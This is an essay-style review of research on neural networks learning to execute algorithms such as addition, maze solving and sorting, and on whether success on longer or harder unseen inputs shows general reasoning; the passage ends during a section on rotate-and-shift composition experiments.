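# Does learning to execute algorithms on unseen inputs show general reasoning?

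## Learning to execute an algorithm, and what counts as an unseen input

An algorithm is a fixed step-by-step procedure that gives the right output for every input of a certain kind. Column addition is one, as are the usual methods for sorting a list or finding a way through a maze. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, can learn from examples to produce the outputs of such procedures. A network executes an algorithm when it does the steps itself, without using a calculator or handing a program to another machine. Researchers typically train a network on small inputs and test it on larger ones. Some take success on the larger inputs as evidence that the network has learned a general procedure, and perhaps that it can reason in general. Others see a skill limited to one task, format and test, and a third group rejects the choice between these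 two views.

### Adding 478 and 256

A schoolchild adds 478 and 256 from the right. She adds 8 and 6 to get 14, so she writes 4 and carries 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so she writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, so the answer is 734. Each step depends only on the two digits in the column and the incoming carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different steps to know. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which taught a small model to add one column at a time, counted 242 because it also allowed for blank cells. Anyone who knows all the steps and never loses her place can add numbers of any length. Adding two 50-digit numbers takes fifty steps instead of three but requires no new knowledge.

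Instead of such a rule, a network normally gets many thousands of examples, each pairing an input, such as 478+256, with the correct output, in this case 734. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct one and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the correct output more probable. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) write the training data as pairs (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where f is the function the network should learn to compute. They call this algorithm induction, because the network has to work out a single procedure from examples of its inputs and outputs. In what they call learning to execute, each example also contains the source code πᵢ of a program, so the data are triples (πᵢ, xᵢ, fᵢ(xᵢ)), and the network has to predict the program's output. This is more ambitious because the procedure can change from one example to the next.

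### One symbol at a time

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are most of the networks in recent work on algorithms. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text (in the simplest case, single digits). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a list of numbers, adds a signal for the token's place in the sequence (the positional encoding), and passes the result through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer takes a weighted average of the lists at that position and the earlier ones, then transforms the result. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the next token. The transformer appends that token to its input and repeats the process.

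*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) points out that long addition runs from right to left, while language models write from left to right. To add 478 and 256, a network must first write the 7 of 734. Because 4 + 2 is only 6, it must already have worked out that the tens column will send a carry. Changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer, since 444 + 555 is 999 but 444 + 556 is 1000. Even in a 50-digit sum, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last column. Many experiments avoid this problem by having the network write the answer backwards, a task that *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) calls reverse addition.

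A transformer has to do all the work for its first output symbol in one pass through its layers, and it has the same number of layers for a 3-digit sum as for a 50-digit one. As Nye and colleagues observed, it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem before it produces an output. According to the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, if the network calculates with a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a single pass can recognise only what circuits in the class TC⁰ can. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and as the input gets longer, their size grows at most polynomially and their depth stays the same.

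Addition is possible within this limit, because a transformer could in principle work out many carries at once, as hardware adders do. If it instead used the school method and handled one column per layer, it could not finish in one pass when the numbers have more columns than it has layers. The limit matters more for problems with no known parallel method of this kind. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives repeated squaring and the composition of permutations as examples of tasks that are hard to do in parallel.

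A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes before its answer adds another pass through the layers, and later passes can read that token. Free-form intermediate text is called a chain of thought, while a scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps in a format that the experimenter fixes. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that larger step budgets keep making more problems solvable. For any reasonable step budget r(n) that is at least the input length n, some problems can't be solved in r(n) steps (up to a constant factor) but can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) steps, for any ε > 0.

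All of these theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training finds that setting. In practice, writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve accuracy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 at its minimal and maximal reasoning settings, counting an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits are right. With more reasoning, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 98.4% on addition and from 14.2% to 97.8% on multiplication, which requires much more intermediate work.

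### Longer, harder, and exactly right

Most of these experiments score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. If the correct answer is 734, then 744 scores zero, although two of its three digits are correct. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), a typical recent example, requires even the marker that ends the output to be in place. This measure is harsh for long answers. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 61% of 50-digit answers entirely right. But exact match is appropriate for testing whether the network has learned the algorithm, because partial credit also rewards many rules that only resemble addition.

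Length extrapolation, which papers usually call length generalization, is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. The *Stabilizing Extrapolation* experiments, for example, train on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and test on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. Test inputs from the same range as the training inputs are in-distribution, and those from outside it are out-of-distribution. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) fine-tunes a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 25,600 examples of addition with 1 to 12 digits. The model scored 91.5% on sums in that range, 13.0% on sums of 13 to 20 digits, and 0% on sums of 21 to 30 digits.

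An instance can also be harder without being longer. Suppose a network has trained on 50-digit sums in which each carry travels only a column or two. A test sum of forty-nine 4s and a final 5, plus fifty 5s, has the same length as the training sums, but a single carry runs through all fifty columns. Difficulty extrapolation, also called easy-to-hard generalization, is correct performance on instances that need more computation than any in training. Larger mazes are the usual example. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) similarly separates length from difficulty, with one test for longer text and another for more reasoning steps.

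### Four levels of unseen input

An input can be new to a network in quite different ways, and much of the disagreement about these experiments comes from the single word "unseen". Four levels are worth keeping apart:

- New inputs of the same size. The network has never met 478 + 256, but it has met plenty of other 3-digit sums.
- Larger or harder inputs. The network has trained on sums of up to 8 digits, say, and now faces 50.
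- A changed rule or format. In base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, 478 + 256 is 745.
- A different algorithm. The network has trained on addition and now has to sort a list or solve a maze.

Success on new inputs of the same size as the training examples is weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm, particularly when the inputs are small. A large network could memorise a good part of the 810,000 ordered pairs of 3-digit numbers, but memory alone would not help with 50-digit numbers, which form about 8 × 10⁹⁹ pairs. More than one rule can also fit the same training data. If the training examples have up to 8 digits, a rule that adds correctly up to eight columns and goes wrong at the ninth fits all of them. A shortcut is a rule like this, which gives the right answers on the training range but differs from the intended algorithm outside it.

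*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) makes the point mathematically for an idealised transformer. It treats the number of training examples and their length as separate resources, and shows that when the examples are shorter than some task-dependent length, some competing rules fit them equally well. It also explains why the field gives length extrapolation so much weight. Researchers take it to show that a transformer has learned the underlying algorithm and not a heuristic that works only at certain lengths.

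Changing the rule tests whether a model's skill transfers to a variant of the task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, argued that a model with a general grasp of addition should do about as well in other bases as in base 10. They gave GPT-4 and three other models of that time two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To check that the models understood the instruction, they also asked for the next whole number after a given one, which requires knowing when a digit rolls over in that base. GPT-4 did substantially worse in the unfamiliar bases than in base 10, and Wu and colleagues concluded that its skill depended at least partly on procedures that did not transfer.

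*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports a later experiment on number bases in which GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base. The problems were different, so this is not an exact replication, but base 9 now seems a poor example of something language models cannot do. The test design is still useful, and experimenters can combine it with changes in length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a test in both base 7 and base 10, at ten different digit counts each, so experimenters can tell whether the unfamiliar rule or the extra length causes the errors.

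The dispute is about how strongly success at one level is evidence of success at the next. Nobody doubts that a network that scores 100% exact match on 50-digit sums, after training on 8-digit ones, has done more than memorise. People disagree about how much, if at all, this should raise our confidence that the same network could add in base 9, and about whether it is any evidence that the network could sort lists or solve mazes. Success at one level doesn't logically imply success at the next. A mechanical adding machine with decimal wheels can add longer numbers if its maker fits more wheels, but it will still carry at ten when the problem is in base 9, and it cannot sort a list.

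### "Learning to Execute" (2014)

*Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014), which gave the subject its name, tested only the easiest level. It trained a network to read a short Python program and write down what the program prints. One example sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The programs could contain addition, subtraction, multiplication, variables, if-statements and loops, but no nested loops. The network was an LSTM, a design that predates the transformer. It read its input once, one character at a time, and kept what it needed in a memory of fixed size, so the programs had to be ones that a single left-to-right pass with constant memory can evaluate. The network had about 2.5 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and it started training with no built-in information that "+" means addition or that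 7 follows 6.

Two settings controlled the difficulty, length (the number of digits in the program's numbers) and nesting (the number of times operations could be combined). Training directly on the hardest setting worked poorly. A curriculum that started with one-digit numbers and raised the difficulty whenever progress stalled sometimes did worse than no curriculum. The best approach on programs mixed this gradual curriculum with examples of random difficulty throughout. Zaremba and Sutskever suspected that a network given only easy examples at first uses its whole memory for them and must then reorganise it all when longer numbers arrive, whereas a few hard examples from the start keep some memory free. They did not test this hypothesis.

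With the mixed curriculum, the network reached 99% accuracy on adding two 9-digit numbers. On programs, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer and the nesting deeper. In the printed samples, it usually succeeded when the answer was already in the program and it only had to evaluate an if-statement and copy the right number. For 5997 − 738, it answered 5229 instead of 5259. For a loop that starts from 1079 and adds 4729 ten times, it answered 48009 instead of 48369. The size and last digit were right but the middle digits were wrong, which does not look much like a single slip in an otherwise faithful execution.

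The 99% figure is the share of individual characters the network predicted correctly. As it predicted each digit, the experimenters gave it the correct earlier digits of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. For ten-character answers, 99% of characters correct could mean that anywhere from 90% to 99% of answers were entirely correct.

Zaremba and Sutskever kept the test programs separate from the training programs, but drew both from the same distribution, with the same range of lengths and nesting. In a section headed "Critique", they listed simpler rules that would score well. A network could add each column and ignore carries, which gets 412 + 256 right but gives 624 instead of 734 for 478 + 256. Or it could memorise all two-digit sums and break longer additions into two-digit ones. They did not know how far their network's rule was from the real algorithm, and they wrote that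 testing on data very different from the training data would help them find out. The later work on length extrapolation follows that suggestion.

### What "general reasoning" means

Whether any of this bears on general reasoning depends on what the term means, and there is no agreed definition. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post on how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive, offers a useful one. It defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to apply that sort of thinking in novel situations. The post describes this definition as incomplete and open to dispute, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

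Adding 50-digit numbers is a good test of careful thinking, because it takes fifty steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. But it doesn't test novelty well, because the fiftieth column works the same way as the third. Adding in base 9 is a little more novel, and running a different algorithm is much more so. A network could therefore be excellent at long sums and still lack half of what the definition requires.

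People can't reliably execute every simple algorithm either. The post's example is seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, a simple game that hardly anyone could play in their head without tools or long training. Similarly, few people could add two 50-digit numbers without paper. The author adds that a task feels like something any intelligence should manage only when it is close to human experience.

Judging novelty is even harder for commercial language models. A 50-digit sum is clearly out-of-distribution for a small network trained on sums below 20 digits, but the post's author, reviewing it 18 months later, knew of no good account of what lies inside or outside the distribution of commercial models' training data. In 2025, Bie and colleagues asked leading models for only the answer to sums of up to 100 digits, and accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model without a code tool. In a more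 recent comparison by Mohsenvand, which allowed long written working, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of 220 problems, including sums of up to 1,000 digits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 207, and all three erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. An outsider who doesn't know how long the sums in the training data were cannot tell whether the models extrapolated to longer sums or had practised at those lengths.

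## The view that extrapolation shows a learned algorithm

Researchers who train a small network from scratch avoid that problem because they choose every training example and know how long the longest one was. When such a network then solves much larger problems, many of these researchers conclude that it has learned the algorithm.

Proponents argue that no memorised table can cover the infinitely many larger inputs, and that random guessing would match a 512-bit answer only about once in 10¹⁵⁴ attempts. If a network still answers correctly on inputs larger than any in its training data, they say, the best explanation is that it has learned the procedure, because the procedure stays the same as the input grows. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of this view, taking easy-to-hard generalization to suggest that models capable of genuine reasoning learn procedures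 that carry over to more complex inputs, rather than merely interpolating between training examples.

Inferring a learned algorithm from extrapolation is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how thoroughly the experiments test rival explanations.

### A block that repeats

To get round the fixed number of layers in an ordinary network, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers over and over. The experimenters could train such a network on easy problems and then repeat the block more times on hard ones. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, took this design much further. They write the network as

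f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where p turns the problem x into an array of numbers, the block r transforms that array m times, and h reads the answer off the result. All the layers are convolutional, which means that each number in the new array depends only on its neighbours in the old one, by the same rule everywhere. The network therefore accepts a maze of any size. But each layer carries information only one pixel further, so a path across a large maze needs many repetitions.

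The earlier networks, trained on 9×9 mazes, had solved mazes only up to 13×13. When they ran for many more repetitions than in training, their answers got worse, and sometimes they failed entirely. Bansal and colleagues call this overthinking. They suspected that small distortions build up in the array until it no longer retains the problem the network was solving, and they made two changes.

The first, called recall, joins a fresh copy of the problem to the array before every repetition, so the block receives [φ, x] instead of the array φ alone. The second is a progressive training routine. It runs the block a random number of times, n, treats the result as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution in another k repetitions, where k is also random and n + k is at most 30. This gives the network practice at repairing half-finished solutions. It also makes it hard for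 the network to learn behaviour specific to one repetition, such as the fifth, because the network has no reliable signal of which repetition it is on. Training minimises (1 − α) times the error after a full 30 repetitions plus α times the error from the progressive routine. The best value of α was 1 for one task and 0.01 for another.

There were three tasks. In prefix sums, each output bit records whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so 1011 becomes 1101. In mazes, the network marks the shortest path. In chess puzzles, it marks the best move. Bansal and colleagues report these peak accuracies:

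| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Fixed-depth network | Repeated block | Block with recall | Recall and progressive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 0% | 0% | 96.19% | 97.12% |
| Mazes | 9×9 | 59×59 | 0% | 0% | 82.72% | 97.30% |
| Chess puzzles | 600,000 easiest | next 100,000 | 61.17% | 78.81% | 82.12% | 82.69% |

The best maze networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. One 801×801 maze took 20,000 repetitions, though training never used more than 30.

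The chess result is much weaker evidence for a learned algorithm. A chessboard has a fixed size, so the argument from infinitely many larger inputs doesn't apply, and the harder puzzles are those that people on Lichess found harder. Accuracy was about 94% on new puzzles of the training difficulty and 83% on the next 100,000, and Bansal and colleagues saw an apparent ceiling on much harder ones. A fixed-depth network got 61%, so most of the test puzzles didn't need extra repetitions. Tran and colleagues point out that recurrent networks of this kind have no explicit way to check a candidate solution or backtrack, which seems a plausible reason why the chess and maze results differ.

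Bansal and colleagues also interfered with their networks in the middle of a run. I would find this more persuasive than further accuracy results if not for one problem, described below.

Researchers let a network solve a 13×13 maze, then replaced its working array with zeros after 50 repetitions. Networks with recall solved the maze again. When the researchers instead swapped in the array from a different maze, networks with recall and progressive training returned to the right solution essentially every time, while those without recall never did. In prefix sums, the researchers flipped one input bit after the network had finished. Networks recovered faster when the bit was later in the string, where it affected fewer outputs. This is how a procedure that passes corrections along the string would behave, but not how a stored answer would. However, recall feeds the problem back in at every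 repetition, so the design itself accounts for part of the recovery.

Later attempts to repeat the maze result have had mixed results. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested one of the original trained networks on 100 mazes at each size tested, up to 99×99, and the network solved them all. Tran and colleagues trained new networks with recall on 9×9 mazes. These networks averaged 99.88% at 13×13 but only 73.92% at 31×31, with a standard deviation of 26.01. At the larger size, one run nearly solved the task and another stayed at about 47.9% (the figures are consistent with only two runs). Adding progressive training raised the average only to 75.01%, far below the 97.30% that Bansal and colleagues reported on much larger mazes.

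Bansal and colleagues excluded networks with a training accuracy below 99%, which removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. This exclusion probably doesn't explain the gap, because the new networks with progressive training still averaged 99.17% at 13×13. Whatever the cause, two networks with the same design and the same kind of training data can be almost indistinguishable on small mazes and follow quite different rules on large ones. Success at 31×31 is therefore evidence about the network that achieved it, and much less about other networks trained the same way. Tran and colleagues got reliable results, 99.91% at 31×31, by training towards slightly blurred versions of each correct answer and adding a second network to score the candidate solutions.

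### Tapes, memories and a million steps

*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) had already tested a network on problems with thousands of digits. The network, called a controller, reads one symbol at a time from a tape or grid. At each step it chooses how to move its reading head and which symbol to write, if any. To add two numbers, it has to learn the sums of single digits, how to move across the columns and how to carry. In the main experiments, it learned from a reward for each correct output symbol, without being shown the correct movements. The problems grew longer whenever it reached 100% accuracy.

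With the best version of this training, all ten runs produced a controller that passed the test on 1,000-digit addition. When the task was multiplying a long number by a single digit, all ten runs passed at 100 digits but none passed at 1,000. Testing only up to 100 digits would have given the same evidence of a learned algorithm for both tasks.

String reversal is an even clearer example of success on unseen inputs without learning the correct algorithm. The correct procedure is to move right until the end marker appears, then move left and copy each symbol. Controllers with a large memory reversed new strings perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but failed completely on longer ones. Their internal states suggested that they had instead learned to turn round after at most ten steps. Only longer strings could expose this shortcut. A controller with no memory, and so no way to count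 its steps, learned the correct procedure and generalised perfectly.

In *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers*, Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2021) extended the number of steps much further. Their "Neural Harvard Computer" combines a learned controller with an external memory and separate modules that handle the data, for instance by comparing two numbers. They trained it on 11 algorithms, including sorting, addition and planning, at difficulty levels up to 10, and tested it at levels 100, 500 and 1000. For seven of the 11, all 15 training runs solved every test problem at level 1000. Sorting was the least reliable, with 11 perfect runs out of 15.

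A single sort at level 1000 takes over a million steps, and Tanneberg and colleagues counted it as solved only if every step was right. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step would complete only about 37% of such sorts correctly. The imperfect runs seem to have failed because small changes to the memory accumulated. Some controllers had learned to alter the memory slightly each time they read it, which did no harm on short sequences but eventually corrupted long ones.

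This is strong evidence that the controller learned a procedure that scales, but the experimenters gave it a good deal of help. They designed the data modules by hand or trained them beforehand, and during training they scored each step as well as the final answer. The controller had to learn when to compare two numbers and where to keep the result, but not how to compare them. Because the data modules handled the comparison, a controller that had learned to sort binary numbers could also sort decimal ones without errors or retraining, once it was given new data modules.

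### Training on self-made answers

All these systems have unusual designs, as do the looped transformers that later researchers built on the same idea. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used a standard transformer with 14 million parameters and changed the training data instead. They relied on the fact that a network trained on sums of up to 16 digits will often get 17-digit sums right too.

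Researchers first trained a network on 2 million correctly answered sums of 1 to 16 digits, written in reverse. Then they had it answer 50,000 sums with 17 digits, added those sums to the training data with the network's own answers, and trained it further. The next round used 18 digits, and so on. The network reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums, although the researchers never supplied correct answers for sums longer than 16 digits.

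Reverse addition worked without any check on the model's own answers. With addition in the usual order, starting from sums of up to 10 digits, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds because wrong answers in one round produced more in the next, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. They had noticed that wrong answers to over-long problems are often too short, so they discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. With this length filter, accuracy stayed above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits over 60 rounds.

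Multiplication needed a stricter filter, even though the network wrote out intermediate steps. Without a filter, a network that started from 5-digit by 5-digit problems reached only 13.7% accuracy on 6-by-6 problems after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five networks in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On 5-by-6 problems, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the kept answers were correct. Voting and length filtering together gave near-perfect accuracy on problems up to 9-by-9 by round 31. In mazes with a fixed number of junctions, a unanimous vote of three networks extended the solvable paths from 9 moves to 30.

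Neither filter uses a correct answer, so the longer answers can't have come from a table that somebody supplied. But the network had to extrapolate by only one digit in each round, and by the last round it had trained on sums almost as long as those in the test. It didn't go from 16 digits to 100 in one step, which would have been closer to the kind of extrapolation that Bansal and colleagues tested. A sceptic could say that it learned a rule for 17 digits, then one for 18, and so on.

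The results on copying and reverse addition count against that reading, because the network scored above 99% on a growing number of lengths beyond its training data as the rounds went on. If each round had only patched a rule tied to one length, the network should have stayed about one digit ahead of its training data. Lee and colleagues used this growing margin to add several lengths per round, although they chose those lengths by checking accuracy against correct answers, which wouldn't be available in a real application. On multiplication, a faster schedule cut the rounds needed to reach 10-by-10-digit problems from 41 to 19.

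The networks also memorised their own mistakes. When a wrong answer to a particular 19-digit sum had entered the training data, further rounds made the network more likely to repeat it. Training often still went on to succeed at greater lengths, and the wrong answers were isolated exceptions. A network can therefore both memorise and follow a rule, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

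The method also has some theoretical support. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that repeatedly training a one-layer transformer on its own chains of thought, in tasks where it tracks a changing state, can extend the length of the problems it solves up to the maximum that the set-up allows.

### Which rival explanations survive

Success far outside the training range excludes both a memorised table and rules with a cut-off near the training length, such as turning round after ten steps. It does not exclude a cut-off beyond the longest length tested. Some multiplication controllers passed at 100 digits but failed at 1,000.

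Long tests are much less useful for detecting a rule that fails only on rare inputs. Suppose a network computes each carry in a sum from just the five columns to the right. It goes wrong only if all five add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right. This happens in about one in 2,000 random 100-digit sums, so the rule would score roughly 99.95%, and it would still score about 99.5% at 1,000 digits. Yet it would fail on the earlier 50-digit sum in which one carry runs through every column. Making random sums longer adds more columns but hardly any long carries. Something similar can happen in practice. Knutson and colleagues found that the maze network that was perfect on 99×99 mazes solved only 72% of 9×9 mazes when the start could have more than one open neighbour.

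A network that is right on every input may not be running the algorithm the experimenters had in mind. The addition controllers of Zaremba and colleagues learned three different routes over the columns, all of them correct. This is consistent with the claim that the network learned an algorithm, but accuracy alone can't identify which one.

It's also unclear how much training contributes to the extrapolation. A convolutional block applies the same rule at every position, so it's not very surprising that a network built from such blocks treats column 500 like column 5. Lee and colleagues avoid most of this objection by using a standard transformer, but they had to control the order of difficulty carefully, and their length filter relies on the experimenters' knowledge that longer problems have longer answers.

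The inference is strongest when it is limited to a specific trained network on a specific task, and when the test problems are many times larger than the training problems and differ in more than size. Extending it to general reasoning requires a further argument, which these experiments do little to support. Bansal and colleagues limit their findings to the domains they tested. Zaremba and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and were disappointed that no single design could solve them all. The only controller that could reverse a string lacked the memory needed to carry a digit.

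## The view that the competence belongs to the benchmark

Sceptics make two objections to treating extrapolation as a sign of general reasoning, often in the same article. The first is that the network has learned only a rule that imitates the algorithm on familiar inputs. The second is that even if the network has learned the algorithm, this is weak evidence about its other abilities. Answering each objection requires different evidence. If a network added 1,000-digit numbers without error, that would be strong evidence that networks can learn addition, but it wouldn't show that the skill extends beyond addition.

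### Copying a 1

The classic argument that networks fail to learn the rule uses copying, an even simpler procedure than addition. In *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus asks the reader to imagine seeing four examples and then to say what goes with 1111. The examples are: 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. The people Marcus asked said 1111. He also trained a small network, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, to copy numbers ending in 0. Given 1111, it generally output 1110.

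The error follows from how the network learns. Back-propagation, the standard training method, changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit is always 0 during training, so its connections never change. The connections into the last output unit change only in response to that unit's own errors. Its correct value is always 0, so it learns to output 0 regardless of what the other three units have learned about copying.

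Marcus also tried giving the last unit more training. He added an input that signalled whether to copy the other four digits or invert them (turning 1110 into 0001, for example). He trained the network to invert all 16 possible inputs, but to copy only numbers ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111.

Marcus's explanation is that copying is an operation on a variable. In f(x) = x, the x is a placeholder, and the rule applies in the same way to any value, familiar or not. Putting a value into the placeholder is called binding. His network had nothing that made it treat all four columns alike. Seven-month-old infants seem to be better at extending a pattern to new items. Marcus and his colleagues played them two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", then new syllables that either kept the pattern or broke it. The infants looked longer when the pattern broke, although they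 had heard none of the test syllables before.

Marcus's argument is narrower than it is often taken to be. He objects that when several rules fit the training data, back-propagation doesn't favour the one that people would choose. He says explicitly that networks can represent rules. For example, a network copies every number if a single unit holds the whole number x and connects to the output with a weight of 1. He also accepts that 1110 is a mathematically sound inference, because no training example ends in 1.

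Other network designs do favour copying. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) compared several networks on the copying task. A plain one-layer network failed on the held-out numbers, but a convolutional one generalised to inputs of any size. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) found that success on unseen symbols depends on how the experimenter encodes the input and trains the network. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) adds that the lack of a preference for copying is unsurprising, since designers build these networks to learn general associations and many of their uses involve no copying.

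Bansal and colleagues' networks were also convolutional, so they treated all positions uniformly, which Marcus's network did not. Marcus can reply that such a network implements rules over variables and is no alternative to them. He may be right, but this reply means dropping the claim that networks can't learn algorithms. The remaining claim is about which networks can learn them and how much of the rule their designers put in.

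Marcus has since extended the argument to large language models. He argues that they have no explicit variables and so struggle with any problem beyond the space of their training examples. He recalls in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that his early networks could generalise a little but made systematic errors far from that space.

People often summarise this as the claim that networks interpolate but cannot extrapolate. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reviews a problem with those terms. On one definition, a prediction is interpolation only if the input lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it is a weighted average of training inputs. Nearly every prediction from high-dimensional data then counts as extrapolation. The definition also doesn't separate Marcus's easy cases from his hard one. Four-digit binary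 numbers are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners, so every new number counts as extrapolation, including the new even numbers that a network copies correctly.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggests a better definition of interpolation as staying on the latent manifold, roughly the smaller surface within the space of possible inputs where the training data lie. This fits Marcus's example, because the even numbers lie on one face of the cube and 1111 does not. But nobody knows the shape of that surface for a language model trained on much of the internet, and it's tempting to place its edge wherever the model starts to fail.

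### Familiar pieces of a calculation

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for the same weakness in the leading language models of early 2023. They represented each problem as a computation graph. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Each number in the calculation is a node, with arrows from the numbers used to calculate it. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of steps that have to happen in sequence.

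There were three tasks:

- Multiplication of numbers with up to five digits each.
- A logic puzzle, known as Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and what they own.
- A dynamic programming problem, which means one solved by building up from smaller versions of itself. Given a list of whole numbers, the model had to choose those with the largest total without taking two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the right choice is 3 and 5.

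Without extra training, accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to about zero on the largest. On 3-digit by 3-digit multiplication, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 59%.

To test whether the models just needed more training, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became highly accurate on new problems within the training range, but its accuracy dropped sharply outside it. They also trained it on scratchpads, which for multiplication covered problems up to 3 digits by 2. The model was then nearly perfect within the training range and failed completely beyond it. Training for far longer, at a cost of $50,000 without scratchpads and $40,000 with them, didn't help.

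Dziri and colleagues explain these results by what they call linearized subgraph matching, in which the model recognises pieces of a calculation that it saw during training and joins them together, without having a general method. They found that the exact sub-calculations in a test problem had appeared in the training data significantly more often when the model got the problem right. As they acknowledge, this is a correlation. Problems made of common pieces may also be easier in other ways.

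Their analysis of individual errors is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Many of the wrong numbers in the models' working were propagation errors, in which the model did a step correctly but used a wrong number from an earlier step. Someone who knew the algorithm and slipped once would produce errors like this. But the models were also tested on 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data, and 82.3% of their correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. A model that got its answers by following its written steps would rarely reach a correct answer after making a mistake in them.

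Shortcuts also explain some partly correct answers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and their first digits largely determine the product's first digit. The models learned these patterns. Zaremba and Sutskever's network had given similar partly correct answers.

So there is good evidence that fine-tuned GPT-3 hadn't learned to multiply. Dziri and colleagues also suggested that transformers may have inherent limits on such tasks, but later results on multiplication make that look much less likely. GPT-5 multiplied very accurately at its maximum reasoning setting, though its score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 59% because the problems and scoring were different. Lee and colleagues' multiplication result is more relevant to the claim about training, because a small standard transformer learned to multiply much larger numbers than it started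 with. Neither result is evidence about the puzzles or the list problems.

### Rotating and shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew which problems were new to the models. The inputs are strings of letters, and the two main operations are "rotate" and "shift". Rotate moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each query asks for a sequence of operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer. If asked to rotate and then shift APPL, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

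On combinations from the training data, the models got everything right. On new combinations, they almost never got both the working and the answer right:

| Trained on | Tested on | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
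| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. This explains the last two rows, because a model that repeats the order it learned still gets the right answer, but with the wrong working. When the researchers instead used shifting and reversing, where the order matters, accuracy on the swapped order was 0% for both.

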